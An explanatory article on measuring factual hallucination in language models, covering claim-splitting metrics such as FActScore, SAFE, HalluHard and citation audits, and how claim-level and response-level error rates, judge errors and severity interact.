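| She won another in Chemistry eight years later | Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911 | She won the 1911 chemistry prize alone | Supported |
| Few careers in science are more inspiring | Dropped as an opinion | | |
| She died in Paris | Marie Curie died in Paris | Died at a sanatorium in the French Alps | Not supported |
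| She died in 1934 | Marie Curie died in 1934 | Died on July 4, 1934 | Supported |

Six of the seven checkable claims pass, so the paragraph has a *factual precision* of 86% and a hallucination rate of 14%. These figures depend a good deal on the size of the claims. If the program had checked whole sentences, two of the three checkable ones would have passed, for a precision of 67%.

### FActScore

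Researchers were already splitting summaries into small units in 2004. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to long answers from language models. They had models write biographies and checked each claim against Wikipedia, and ChatGPT scored 58%.

If $A_y$ is the set of claims in a response $y$, and $C$ is the collection of texts used as evidence, the score for one response is

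$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A model's FActScore is the average of $f(y)$ over the prompts that it responded to.

FActScore averages the share of supported claims across responses, so every response has the same weight, however long it is. Suppose a model writes one response with two claims, both supported, and another with 18 claims, nine of them supported. Its FActScore is the average of 100% and 50%, or 75%. Pooling the claims would give 11 out of 20, or 55%. Some later benchmarks pool claims, so two reported shares of supported claims may not be comparable even if the individual verdicts are comparable.

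*OpenFActScore* (2025), which describes an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind it: whether the evidence supports a claim is beyond debate, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the evidence don't conflict or overlap. The second assumption often fails in real text. A wrong drug dose and a wrong middle initial each count as one error, so a medical answer with one dangerous mistake among 20 claims scores 95%.

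FActScore also has only two steps, splitting and checking, and doesn't drop opinions. Wikipedia is unlikely to support the claim that few careers are more inspiring than Curie's, so the paragraph above would probably score 6 out of 8, or 75%.

Min and colleagues acknowledged that the score ignores *recall*, meaning how much of the relevant information a response includes. A model that answers only "Marie Curie was a physicist" gets 100%. A model can also raise its score by answering only about famous people, because the average leaves out prompts it declined.

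### SAFE, LongFact and F1@K

In 2024, Wei, Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. Their test set, LongFact, has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. Their checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), searches Google instead of a fixed collection.

SAFE splits a response into claims, rewrites them to stand alone and drops those irrelevant to the question. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and writes another query based on what it has found. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. SAFE's verdicts matched existing human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The team behind SAFE examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

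To deal with recall, the team chose a number $K$ of supported claims that a reader might want. If a response has $S$ supported claims and $N$ unsupported ones, then

$$P = \frac{S}{S+N}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P+R_K},$$

and the score is 0 if $S = 0$. $P$ is precision. $R_K$ is a stand-in for recall, which nobody can measure directly because there is no complete list of what an answer ought to contain. It rises with each supported claim until there are $K$ of them, then stays at 1.

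The table compares the Curie paragraph with a longer response that has 50 supported claims and 10 unsupported ones. The LongFact team used the same values of 64 and 178, which are the median and maximum number of claims in the responses they collected.

| | Curie paragraph | Longer response |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| F1@6 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| F1@64 | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| F1@178 | 0.06 | 0.42 |

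The paragraph is slightly better if the reader wants six facts but far worse if they want 64. The right value of $K$ depends on the question. Someone who asks when Curie died, for example, wants one fact.

The formula also rewards some guessing. While $S$ is below $K$, it simplifies to

$$F_1@K = \frac{2S}{K+S+N},$$

which has the same form as SimpleQA's F-score, so one more claim raises the score on average whenever its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. After $S$ reaches $K$, a new claim helps only if it is likelier to pass than the claims already in the response. A large $K$ thus encourages models to keep adding doubtful claims to long answers.

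### Errors in splitting and selecting claims

The score depends on a list of claims that a language model wrote, and that list can misrepresent the response. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) sorted these errors into four kinds: missing context, ambiguity, splitting too finely and changing the meaning. These errors can cancel out the benefit of checking smaller pieces, so splitting a response into claims does not always make fact-checking more accurate.

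A true claim can fail if it loses its context. If the program doesn't rewrite "She won another in Chemistry eight years later" to say who won which prize and when, the search may find nothing, and the judge may call the claim unsupported. A bad rewrite can do as much harm, because if the model counted eight years from the wrong date, it would produce a false claim that the original response never made.

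Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson at Microsoft Research introduced in 2025, tries to prevent this by working out what a sentence means before splitting it into claims. If a sentence has more than one plausible reading and the context doesn't settle it, the program extracts nothing. Of the claims Claimify extracted, 99% followed from the original sentence. But skipping ambiguous sentences means that one that is false on every reading never gets a verdict.

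Code depends even more on context. A program may define a function in one place and call it in another, and a judge that searches the web for the call alone will conclude that the function does not exist. In their HalluHard benchmark, Fan and colleagues therefore judge each code response as a whole.

The choice of which statements to check also affects the score. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) argue that FActScore and SAFE wrongly treat every statement as checkable, so their metric, VeriScore, extracts only claims that evidence could verify. This filtering matters little in a biography but a lot in an answer full of advice or hypothetical examples. A model's VeriScore on biographies did not necessarily predict its score on other long answers, so a good FActScore may be weak evidence of accuracy in other kinds of writing.

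Obvious claims can inflate a score. If the Curie paragraph also said that she was a person, a woman and a scientist, its precision would rise from 6/7 to 9/10 and its hallucination rate would fall from 14% to 10%, although the error would still be there. F1@64 would also rise, from 0.17 to 0.24. Core (2024) showed that such padding, including repeated claims, can raise FActScore. It proposes a filter between splitting and checking that keeps a set of claims that don't repeat one another, favoring informative ones.

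A passage can also be false even when every claim extracted from it is true. Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie took over her husband's post at the Sorbonne. Soon afterwards, he died in a street accident." The accident came first, and she got the post because of it. If the program splits this into "Marie Curie took over her husband's post at the Sorbonne" and "Marie Curie's husband died in a street accident", both claims pass, because the split drops the words "soon afterwards", which contained the error.

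MontageLie, a benchmark from 2025, consists of texts that arrange true statements to suggest a false order of events. Existing detectors had an AUROC below 0.65 on it, where 0.5 is chance. These detectors included both judges that read the whole text and methods that split it into claims, so splitting is not the only cause. Checking the order of events separately from the individual facts improved the results. People rarely write such texts by accident, and the benchmark does not measure how often models do, but any claim-level score will tend to miss them.

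### Evidence missing from search results

Even a well-written claim can get the wrong verdict if the judge sees too little evidence. The search service that SAFE uses returns only short extracts from web pages. Fan and colleagues warn that the supporting passage may be in a table, a footnote or a later section that the extract leaves out. An ambiguous extract can also seem to confirm a false claim.

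In one example, a model cited a physics review article for the claim that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks can contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the extracts showed only a general review of the subject. A judge with the full text found the passage and accepted the claim. Missing evidence of this kind explained about half the cases in which the full-text judge was right about a claim's content and SAFE was wrong.

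### HalluHard

HalluHard, from February 2026, addresses this by making models cite their sources and having the judge read them. It starts from 950 questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. The team chose papers and guidelines from 2023 or earlier so that models would probably have trained on them. Half of the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, because obscure material is harder to recall. The programming questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

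After the model under test answers a question, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers. Every question comes with an instruction to put a citation next to each factual claim.

For the first three subjects, the judge works as follows:

1. A language model extracts claims together with their citations. To limit costs, the team used 100 starting questions per subject and sampled five claims from each answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject.
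2. Another model plans searches, fetching five possible sources at a time for up to five rounds and stopping early if it has enough evidence.
3. The program downloads the most promising sources, typically up to two web pages and one PDF in each round. It cuts the text into blocks and keeps the most relevant ones, about 1,500 words in all.
4. The judge, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web for itself takes over.

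A claim is hallucinated if it fails either test. The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number of extracted claims that the judge could verify.

Both tests are strict. Under the instructions for legal claims, a wrong year or page number fails a citation, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. The extractor also keeps a proposition and its citation together, so one "claim" may contain several facts. If one of the two facts in "She died in Paris in 1934" were wrong, the sentence and its citation would probably count as a single hallucinated claim, while FActScore would count one error and one correct fact. This raises HalluHard's hallucination rates compared with benchmarks that split claims more finely.

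For programming questions, the judge looks for invented packages, installation commands and functions. One of these makes the whole response hallucinated.

### How well the judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students extracted and labelled claims from ten responses to the research questions. This took about ten hours and produced a little over 120 claims. The automatic extractor found every claim the students found, plus seven valid ones that at least one student had missed, and made one mistake.

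| Agreement | Does the cited work exist as described? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| One person with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with both people | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with both people | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with both people | 94.0% | 81.8% |

HalluHard's judge is about six points better than SAFE at deciding whether the source supports the claim. With so few claims, that amounts to six or seven verdicts, and claims from the same response are likely to resemble one another. The comparison with people may also overstate the judge's accuracy, because it uses labels that the two students agreed on, which probably leaves out the most debatable claims.

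In a separate check, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts on legal claims and agreed with the judge on the citation in 94% of cases and on the content in 86%. The reviewer could see the judge's decisions, which may have made agreement more likely.

Many disagreements were about strictness. The judge rejected one citation because it gave an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. It also rejected a claim that the psychologist Carol Dweck's book on learning recommends guiding students with questions, because the book does not contain the sample questions that the model added. It was too lenient in a trademark case, where it accepted a general rule about puns that the court never stated. The two students had similar disagreements with each other, mostly over whether a source must use the claim's own terms. FActScore assumes that whether a source supports a claim is beyond debate,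 and that assumption evidently fails for material like this.

### HalluHard results

| Hallucination rate | Average | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 96.9% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
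| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

All the models in the paper date from 2025, so these rates are for an earlier generation. The paper's introduction lists a rate of about 30% for both models with web search, but the detailed results list 38.2% for GPT-5.2.

The average combines three rates based on claims with one based on whole responses. Without programming, the average is 30.6% for Opus 4.5 with search and 45.7% for GPT-5.2, so the gap grows from 8 points to 15. Search didn't always help, and it slightly raised Opus's rate on programming and GPT-5.2's on law.

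The two tests show what search fixed and what it didn't. Fan and colleagues report how many claims for the research questions had a bad citation. Subtracting these from all hallucinated claims leaves those that cite a real work for something it doesn't support.

| Share of claims, research questions | Bad citation | Real work, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6% | 46% |
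| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7% | 23% |

GPT-5.2 invented far fewer references when it could search, but it misdescribed real ones about as often. A reader who only checks that a cited paper exists would miss nearly all of the remaining errors.

Opus improved on both counts, possibly because of the sources it chose. It cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a search link. Encyclopedia articles are easier to read and describe correctly. Opus may have been more careful or may have relied on easier material, and we can't tell which from the hallucination rate.

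In the three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose as conversations went on, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Of the 166 bad references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first answers to research questions, 34 reappeared later. More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning and 29%, 34% and 26% at low, medium and high effort.

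The team also asked 350 short questions about items that were either obscure or invented. They could compare the two kinds directly for artworks and research papers, where models tended to abstain on the invented items and get the obscure ones wrong. A benchmark that contains only invented items may therefore underestimate how often a model hallucinates about real but obscure ones.

### Claims without a citation

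HalluHard's extractor skips claims that have no citation. If a model cites sources for Curie's birth and prizes but not for her death, the judge receives only five claims, all supported, and the hallucination rate falls from 14% to zero. The false claim about her death is still in the answer, but it is no longer counted among the hallucinations or in the total number of claims.

Models are told to cite every factual claim, which limits the problem if they comply. Some answers seem to have had few citations, judging by the number of claims extracted. The program could take up to five claims from each of 300 answers to legal questions, or 1,500 in total. It got 1,184 from Opus at low reasoning effort and 1,454 at high effort.

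Fan and colleagues argue that sampling a fixed number of claims keeps models comparable even if some write less than others. Sampling does stop long answers from dominating the total, but it measures precision and not recall, so a model that makes one safe claim per answer would still get a very low hallucination rate.

### Citations from research agents

Research agents search the web many times and write a report with links. Several papers from 2026 have measured how often those links, and other references that models give, are wrong. The simplest test is whether a link works. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that between 5.4% and 18.5% of links from ten models did not open. A link can fail because a real page has moved or disappeared, so the paper counts invented addresses separately. These ranged from 3.0% of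 links for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent. The Gemini agent also had one of the better scores for report quality, so an agent that writes good reports can still invent many links.

The same paper tested three models on expert questions in 32 academic fields, and the number of links per answer varied widely.

| | Links per answer | Links that don't open | Dead links per answer |
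|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 46.4 | 8.5% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.3 | 9.4% | 2.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7 | 4.2% | 0.4 |

The last column is the product of the other two. A higher share of Claude's links are dead than of GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5.1 has more dead links per answer.

The differences are even larger for academic references. An audit of ten models, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), found that 11.4% of references from GPT-5-mini were fabricated, compared with 56.8% from Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references in response to the same prompts, so Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated at least seven times as many.

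GPT-5-mini had the best result in that audit but a hallucination rate of 92.6% on HalluHard's research questions. The prompts differed, and the audit checks only whether a reference is real, while HalluHard also checks whether it supports the claim.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran three checks on reports by 14 models. A program tested whether each link opened, and a language model judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the specific facts in the sentence that cited it.

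| | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Onweller and colleagues call the last column factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports each statement, so a true statement with the wrong link fails. They took 130 questions from two benchmarks, but the results may come from only 30 questions per model, because the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth.

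Their program treats uncited sentences the opposite way from HalluHard, applying a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. This makes false statements harder to miss, but a link can fail the check over a sentence it was not cited to support.

Surprisingly, when Onweller and colleagues raised the maximum number of an agent's tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported their sentences fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but it is 42 percentage points, or about half the starting level. At every setting, more than 92% of links still opened and more than 92% of pages were on topic.

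Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine. The scoring method could also cause part of the drop. An agent that has read more pages may write sentences that combine facts from two of them and cite both. The judge compares the sentence with one page at a time, so both citations would fail even if the two pages together supported every word. Checking each sentence against all its cited pages at once would show how much of the drop remains.

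## Claim-level and response-level verdicts compared

Suppose a model writes 100 responses with 10 claims each, and 50 of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The claim-level hallucination rate is 5%. The response-level rate, here the share of responses with at least one wrong claim, depends on how the errors are spread across responses. It is 50% if each error is in a different response, but 5% if five responses contain all 50 errors.

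Errors that fall at random give a rate between these two. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is wrong, and suppose that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. A response with $n$ claims is then free of errors with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it contains at least one with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

For the 10-claim responses above, this gives about 40%.

| Share of claims wrong | 5 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims | 100 claims |
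|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% | 99% |

When $P$, the share of responses with at least one error, is small, doubling the number of claims per response roughly doubles it. As $P$ approaches 100%, further errors mostly occur in responses that already contain one, so $P$ barely changes.

### Clustering, length and pooling

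Real errors tend to cluster. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get much of a biography wrong, and in HalluHard, models repeated their own earlier mistakes. Clustering concentrates errors in fewer responses, so the formula usually overestimates the share of responses that contain an error. It can also underestimate that share, for example if a model ends nearly every response with exactly one invented reference.

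Differences in length, like clustering, lower the share of responses that contain an error. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong at random, and half the responses have 2 claims while the other half have 18. The average is still 10 claims, but about 10% of the short responses and 60% of the long ones contain an error. That makes 35% overall, compared with 40% if every response had 10 claims.

Pooling claims from all responses can make the two rates diverge even more, because long responses supply most of the claims. Suppose a model writes 90 short responses with 2 correct claims each, and 10 long responses with 40 claims each, 8 of them wrong in each response. The pooled claim rate is 80/580, or 14%, and the response rate is 10%. Applying the formula to the pooled rate and the average of 5.8 claims per response would predict a response rate of 58%.

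### OpenAI's paired figures

OpenAI's two published error rates for the same ChatGPT traffic cover different errors. The claim rate includes minor and major errors, whereas the response rate is the share of responses with at least one major error (*GPT-5 System Card*, 2025).

OpenAI's chart of these results, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, also gives the average number of correct claims per response, which is 7.7 for o3. Since 87.3% of o3's claims were correct, it made about 8.8 claims per response in total. The next table uses these totals to compare the formula's prediction for errors of any kind with the published rate for major errors.

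| | Claims per response | Wrong claims | Responses with any error, by the formula | Responses with a major error, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 4.5% | 29% | 4.8% |
| o3 | 8.8 | 12.7% | 70% | 22.0% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 9.6% | 48% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 12.9% | 66% | 20.6% |

The published response rates are a third or less of the predictions. Leaving out minor errors probably explains much of the gap, and clustering could explain some. The figures also set a minimum for the share of errors that were major. Per 100 responses, o3 made about 112 wrong claims, and 22 responses had a major error, so at least 22 of the 112 claims, or about a fifth, were major errors. For gpt-5-thinking, the minimum is about 14%.

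The definitions also affect how much a new model seems to have improved. From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the claim rate fell by 65% and the response rate by 78%. If both rates counted the same errors, and response length and the clustering of errors stayed the same, the response rate could not fall by a larger percentage than the claim rate. Shorter responses explain part of the difference. The rest is because either a smaller share of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, or its major errors were more clustered.

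For GPT-5.2 Thinking, from December 2025, the news site Aigazine reports that 0.8% of claims were wrong and 5.8% of responses had a major error. Each flagged response must contain at least one wrong claim, so however the errors are distributed, responses must average at least 5.8/0.8, or about 7.3, claims (slightly fewer, allowing for rounding). The formula also gives about seven claims per response, but the true number could be several times higher. In the August data, the same method gives 1.1 claims per response for gpt-5-thinking, which actually made 7.5.

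OpenAI's publications broadly support the GPT-5.2 figures. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) puts the model's hallucination rate with browsing below 1% in each of five areas, including law and finance. *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of answers with search had no errors, which leaves 6.1% with errors. GPT-5.1's corresponding error rate is 8.8%, the same as the rate of major errors that Aigazine gives for that model, so the announcement seems to count answers with only minor errors as error-free.

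Aigazine also gives December figures for GPT-5 Thinking. The claim rate is 1.1%, down from 4.5% in August, but the response rate is 7.3%, up from 4.8%. Greater accuracy alone should have lowered both rates. The grader may have extracted more claims from each response. Additional true claims would lower the claim rate, and closer reading would find major errors in more responses. The prompts or the model version may also have changed. Comparing GPT-5.2's 0.8% with the 4.5% from August would therefore greatly exaggerate the improvement.

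### Newer models

In 2026 OpenAI began reporting results on prompts where users had flagged factual errors in earlier models' answers. In March it found that GPT-5.4's claims on these prompts were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. The formula's flattening at high error rates could explain this gap by itself if about four in five of GPT-5.2's responses to these prompts contained an error. If fewer did, longer responses or a change in how errors cluster must have contributed.

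The gap was larger for GPT-5.5 in April. Its claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If "23% more likely to be correct" means that the error rate fell by 23%, the arithmetic supports this explanation. If both models made the same number of claims per response, about 98% of GPT-5.4's responses would have had to contain an error to produce these figures. If only half of GPT-5.4's responses contained an error, GPT-5.5 would need to make about a quarter more claims per response.

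A user may still prefer GPT-5.5's longer answers because more of each answer is true, but they are almost no better for someone who needs an answer with no errors.

### The grader's agreement with people

OpenAI's 2025 figures come from a grader, a language model with web access. To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently assess claims it had extracted, and they agreed with its verdict on 75% of them. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did.

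An agreement of 75% is surprisingly low if people assessed a random sample of claims. In the August results, the grader passed between 87% and 96% of claims, so a person who approved everything would have agreed with it at least 87% of the time. For agreement to fall to 75%, people must have rejected many claims that the grader passed, but OpenAI says the grader found more errors than people did. More likely, the sample contained far more flagged claims than ordinary traffic does. In that case, the 75% can't show how often the grader is wrong about ordinary claims, and the response rate depends heavily on that error rate.

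### How a judge's mistakes add up

A judge's false positives accumulate over a response in the same way as a model's errors. If the judge wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound claims, independently of one another, it flags an error-free response of $n$ claims with probability $1-(1-f)^n$. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of sound claims will flag 45% of error-free responses with 30 claims. To keep that rate below 5%, it could wrongly flag no more than about one sound claim in 585.

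False positives can inflate the share of responses judged to contain an error by far more percentage points than the share of claims judged wrong. Suppose each response has 30 claims, 1% of claims are wrong, and the judge flags 90% of wrong claims and 2% of correct ones. If claims are independent, the judge flags about 2.9% of claims, compared with the 1% that are wrong. It flags at least one claim in about 58% of responses, while only 26% contain a wrong claim.

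| | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Responses | 26% | 58% |

The measured claim-level rate is off by less than two percentage points, and the response-level rate by 32. Real judges' mistakes probably cluster too, since a judge that misreads a source may reject several claims that rest on it. Clustering would reduce the number of error-free responses the judge flags.

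Having a second judge review every flagged claim would remove most false positives if the two judges made unrelated mistakes. If each wrongly flagged 2% of sound claims, both would flag only 0.04% of them, and just over 1% of responses with 30 sound claims would fail. But if each catches 90% of the wrong claims, together they confirm only 81%. Two language models may also make many of the same mistakes, in which case the second would remove fewer false positives.

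A judge that gives one verdict on the whole response has only one chance to raise a false alarm, but it has to notice a single wrong claim among 30 without checking each one.

### Correcting a measured rate

If an evaluator knows how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, it is possible to estimate the true rate. Let $p$ be the true rate, $t$ the share of hallucinated items that the judge flags and $f$ the share of sound items that it flags. The measured rate $r$ includes both kinds of flag:

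$$r = pt + (1-p)f = f + p(t-f)$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{r-f}{t-f}.$$

Epidemiologists use the same correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. For the useful judge in the first section's 100-answer example, $t = 0.8$, $f = 0.1$ and $r = 0.17$. The formula gives 0.07/0.7, or 10%, which is the true rate.

The correction fails if $t$ and $f$ are equal, because the judge's flags then carry no information. If they are close, dividing by the small difference $t - f$ magnifies any error in the measured rate $r$. With $t = 0.5$ and $f = 0.4$, an error of one percentage point in $r$ becomes an error of ten points in $p$.

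The measured rate is especially hard to correct when hallucinations are rare, because $f$ may be about as large as $r$. Suppose a judge flags 5% of claims and is known to catch 90% of wrong ones. If it wrongly flags two of 100 claims that people have found to be sound, the best estimate of $f$ is 2% and the corrected rate is 3.4%. But two out of 100 is compatible with an $f$ anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. The low end gives a corrected rate of 5.3% and the high end gives an impossible negative rate, so 100 sound claims are far too few here.

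The values of $t$ and $f$ must also come from the same kind of text as the measured rate. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt flagged 99% of factually incorrect answers and 76% of correct ones, across three answering models. Using these averages to correct its results for Mistral alone would give a hallucination rate between 94% and 100%, but the true rate was 51% according to the human labels. The correction fails because GPT-5.4 flagged 98% of Mistral's correct answers, far more than the 76% average. An evaluator comparing several models needs to check the judge separately on each.

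$t$ and $f$ must be measured on the same unit as the rate they correct. A judge's false-positive rate of 2% per claim becomes 45% per 30-claim response, so using the claim-level figure to correct a response rate would leave most of the error in place. The safest approach is to have people check a sample of whole responses. Converting claim-level figures requires assuming how the model's errors and the judge's mistakes cluster within responses.

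### Splitting an answer before giving one verdict

A judge can split a response into claims, check each one and still return a single verdict on the whole. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested whether splitting makes that verdict more accurate. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and classified the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. An answer that was correct but left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

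Zhang compared four sets of instructions for the judge. In the first, the judge split the candidate into claims and checked each against the reference. In the second, it split the reference and checked whether the candidate covered each part. In the third, it did both. In the fourth, it split neither and gave an overall verdict based on criteria such as correctness and completeness.

The 1,200 candidates came from 200 questions in each of three datasets, with two candidates per question. One was an exact copy of the reference. In TruthfulQA, the other was a wrong answer, usually a common misconception. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several valid answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. In both, the other candidate contained only the first half of the stored answers.

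Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite judged with all four sets of instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged with only two of them, the overall verdict and the candidate split. The table gives the range of accuracy across judges.

| | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| Overall verdict | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
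| Split the reference | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| Split both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

On ASQA, splitting the candidate answer into claims was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate than giving one overall verdict, depending on the judge. On TruthfulQA, splitting was as accurate or slightly more accurate. This advantage was statistically significant for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6, but for the other two judges it amounted to four questions or fewer.

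The ASQA results are poor because a list of the candidate's claims can't show what the candidate left out. In one of Zhang's examples, the candidate gives December 6, 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution. The reference also covers the amendment's passage by Congress. A judge that splits the candidate into claims finds only one, confirms it and may well call the answer supported. It would find the omission if it split the reference instead.

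The results for ASQA's incomplete answers fit this explanation. The table shows how many of them each judge correctly classed as partially supported.

| Incomplete ASQA answers recognised | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 55.5% | 16.0% | 12.5% |
| Overall verdict | 70.0% | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Split both | 80.0% | 61.0% | 52.0% |
| Split the reference | 95.0% | 87.0% | 74.5% |

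Splitting both texts was worse than splitting only the reference. On ASQA, splitting both also used 71–74% more tokens than the overall verdict, while splitting only the reference used 28–29% more.

The comparison was not quite even, because the criteria for the overall verdict mentioned completeness and the main instructions for splitting the candidate did not. Zhang therefore wrote another version of the splitting instructions that asked for "factual accuracy and completeness" and tried it on 50 ASQA candidates. Opus 4.6 scored 78% with both the new and the original wording, while three versions of the overall verdict scored between 88% and 94%.

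### Whether an omission counts as an error

Leaving something out is not a hallucination under either of the main definitions, faithfulness or factual correctness. ASQA and QAMPARI therefore test something other than hallucination detection, and TruthfulQA, where splitting the candidate did well, is more relevant. None of the three datasets contains long, mostly true answers with one false detail, where claim-by-claim checking should help most. Splitting only the reference would be a poor choice for such answers, because the judge is not told to check anything the candidate adds.

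Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates, and these labels were more lenient about omissions than the original ones. The two sets differed on nine incomplete ASQA answers, all of which Zhang considered supported because what they said was correct. Under the original labels, an overall verdict was more accurate than splitting the candidate into claims for all the judges tested on this sample, but the order reversed under Zhang's labels.

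| Correct verdicts out of 60, by Zhang's labels | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 54 | 54 | 55 |
| Overall verdict | 52 | 53 | 53 |
| Split the reference | 50 | 51 | 52 |

The differences show that the ranking depends on whether an omission counts as an error. They don't establish that splitting the candidate into claims is better, because they amount to only one to four answers for any one judge and come from a single annotator who may have seen the judges' verdicts.

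Zhang also had Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 write new answers to 50 ASQA questions, and treated their full answers as complete. Judges that split the reference accepted only 16–38% of these answers. Some of the answers probably left out part of the reference, so many of the rejections may be correct under the strict standard. But a benchmark that measured hallucination this way would show a very high rate for answers that might contain nothing false.

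### Choosing a unit

Claim-level verdicts are more useful to a developer who wants to find and fix errors, because each one applies to a particular statement. They also provide more data for the same number of responses, but claims from one response tend to be right or wrong together, so 3,000 claims from 100 responses are less informative than 3,000 unrelated ones. The main weakness of a claim-level error rate is that a model can lower it by adding obvious true claims.

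A response-level rate suits someone who will use an answer as a whole. A lawyer who files a brief with one invented case is in trouble even if all the other citations are real. However, this rate favours short answers. If two models both get 1% of claims wrong, and one writes 10 claims per response while the other writes 30, their response-level rates will be about 10% and 26%.

Publishing the number of claims per response alongside both error rates makes it easier to tell a more accurate model from one that makes fewer claims. Readers can also multiply the claim-level error rate by the average number of claims to get the average number of errors per response, without assuming anything about how errors cluster. In OpenAI's August 2025 data, this average was about 1.1 for o3 and 0.34 for gpt-5-thinking.

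### Severity

Neither rate accounts for how serious an error is. Suppose two models each answer 100 medical questions, with 10 claims per answer. The first gets a study's publication year wrong in 20 answers, and the second recommends a dangerous dose in five. The first model has a claim-level error rate of 2% and a response-level rate of 20%, while the second has rates of 0.5% and 5%. The second model scores better on both measures even though its errors could kill someone.

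OpenAI's original response rate partly dealt with this by counting only responses with major errors. Its more recent *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) count responses with at least one factual error of any size, so response rates from before and after this change are not comparable, and the newer ones contain less information about severity.

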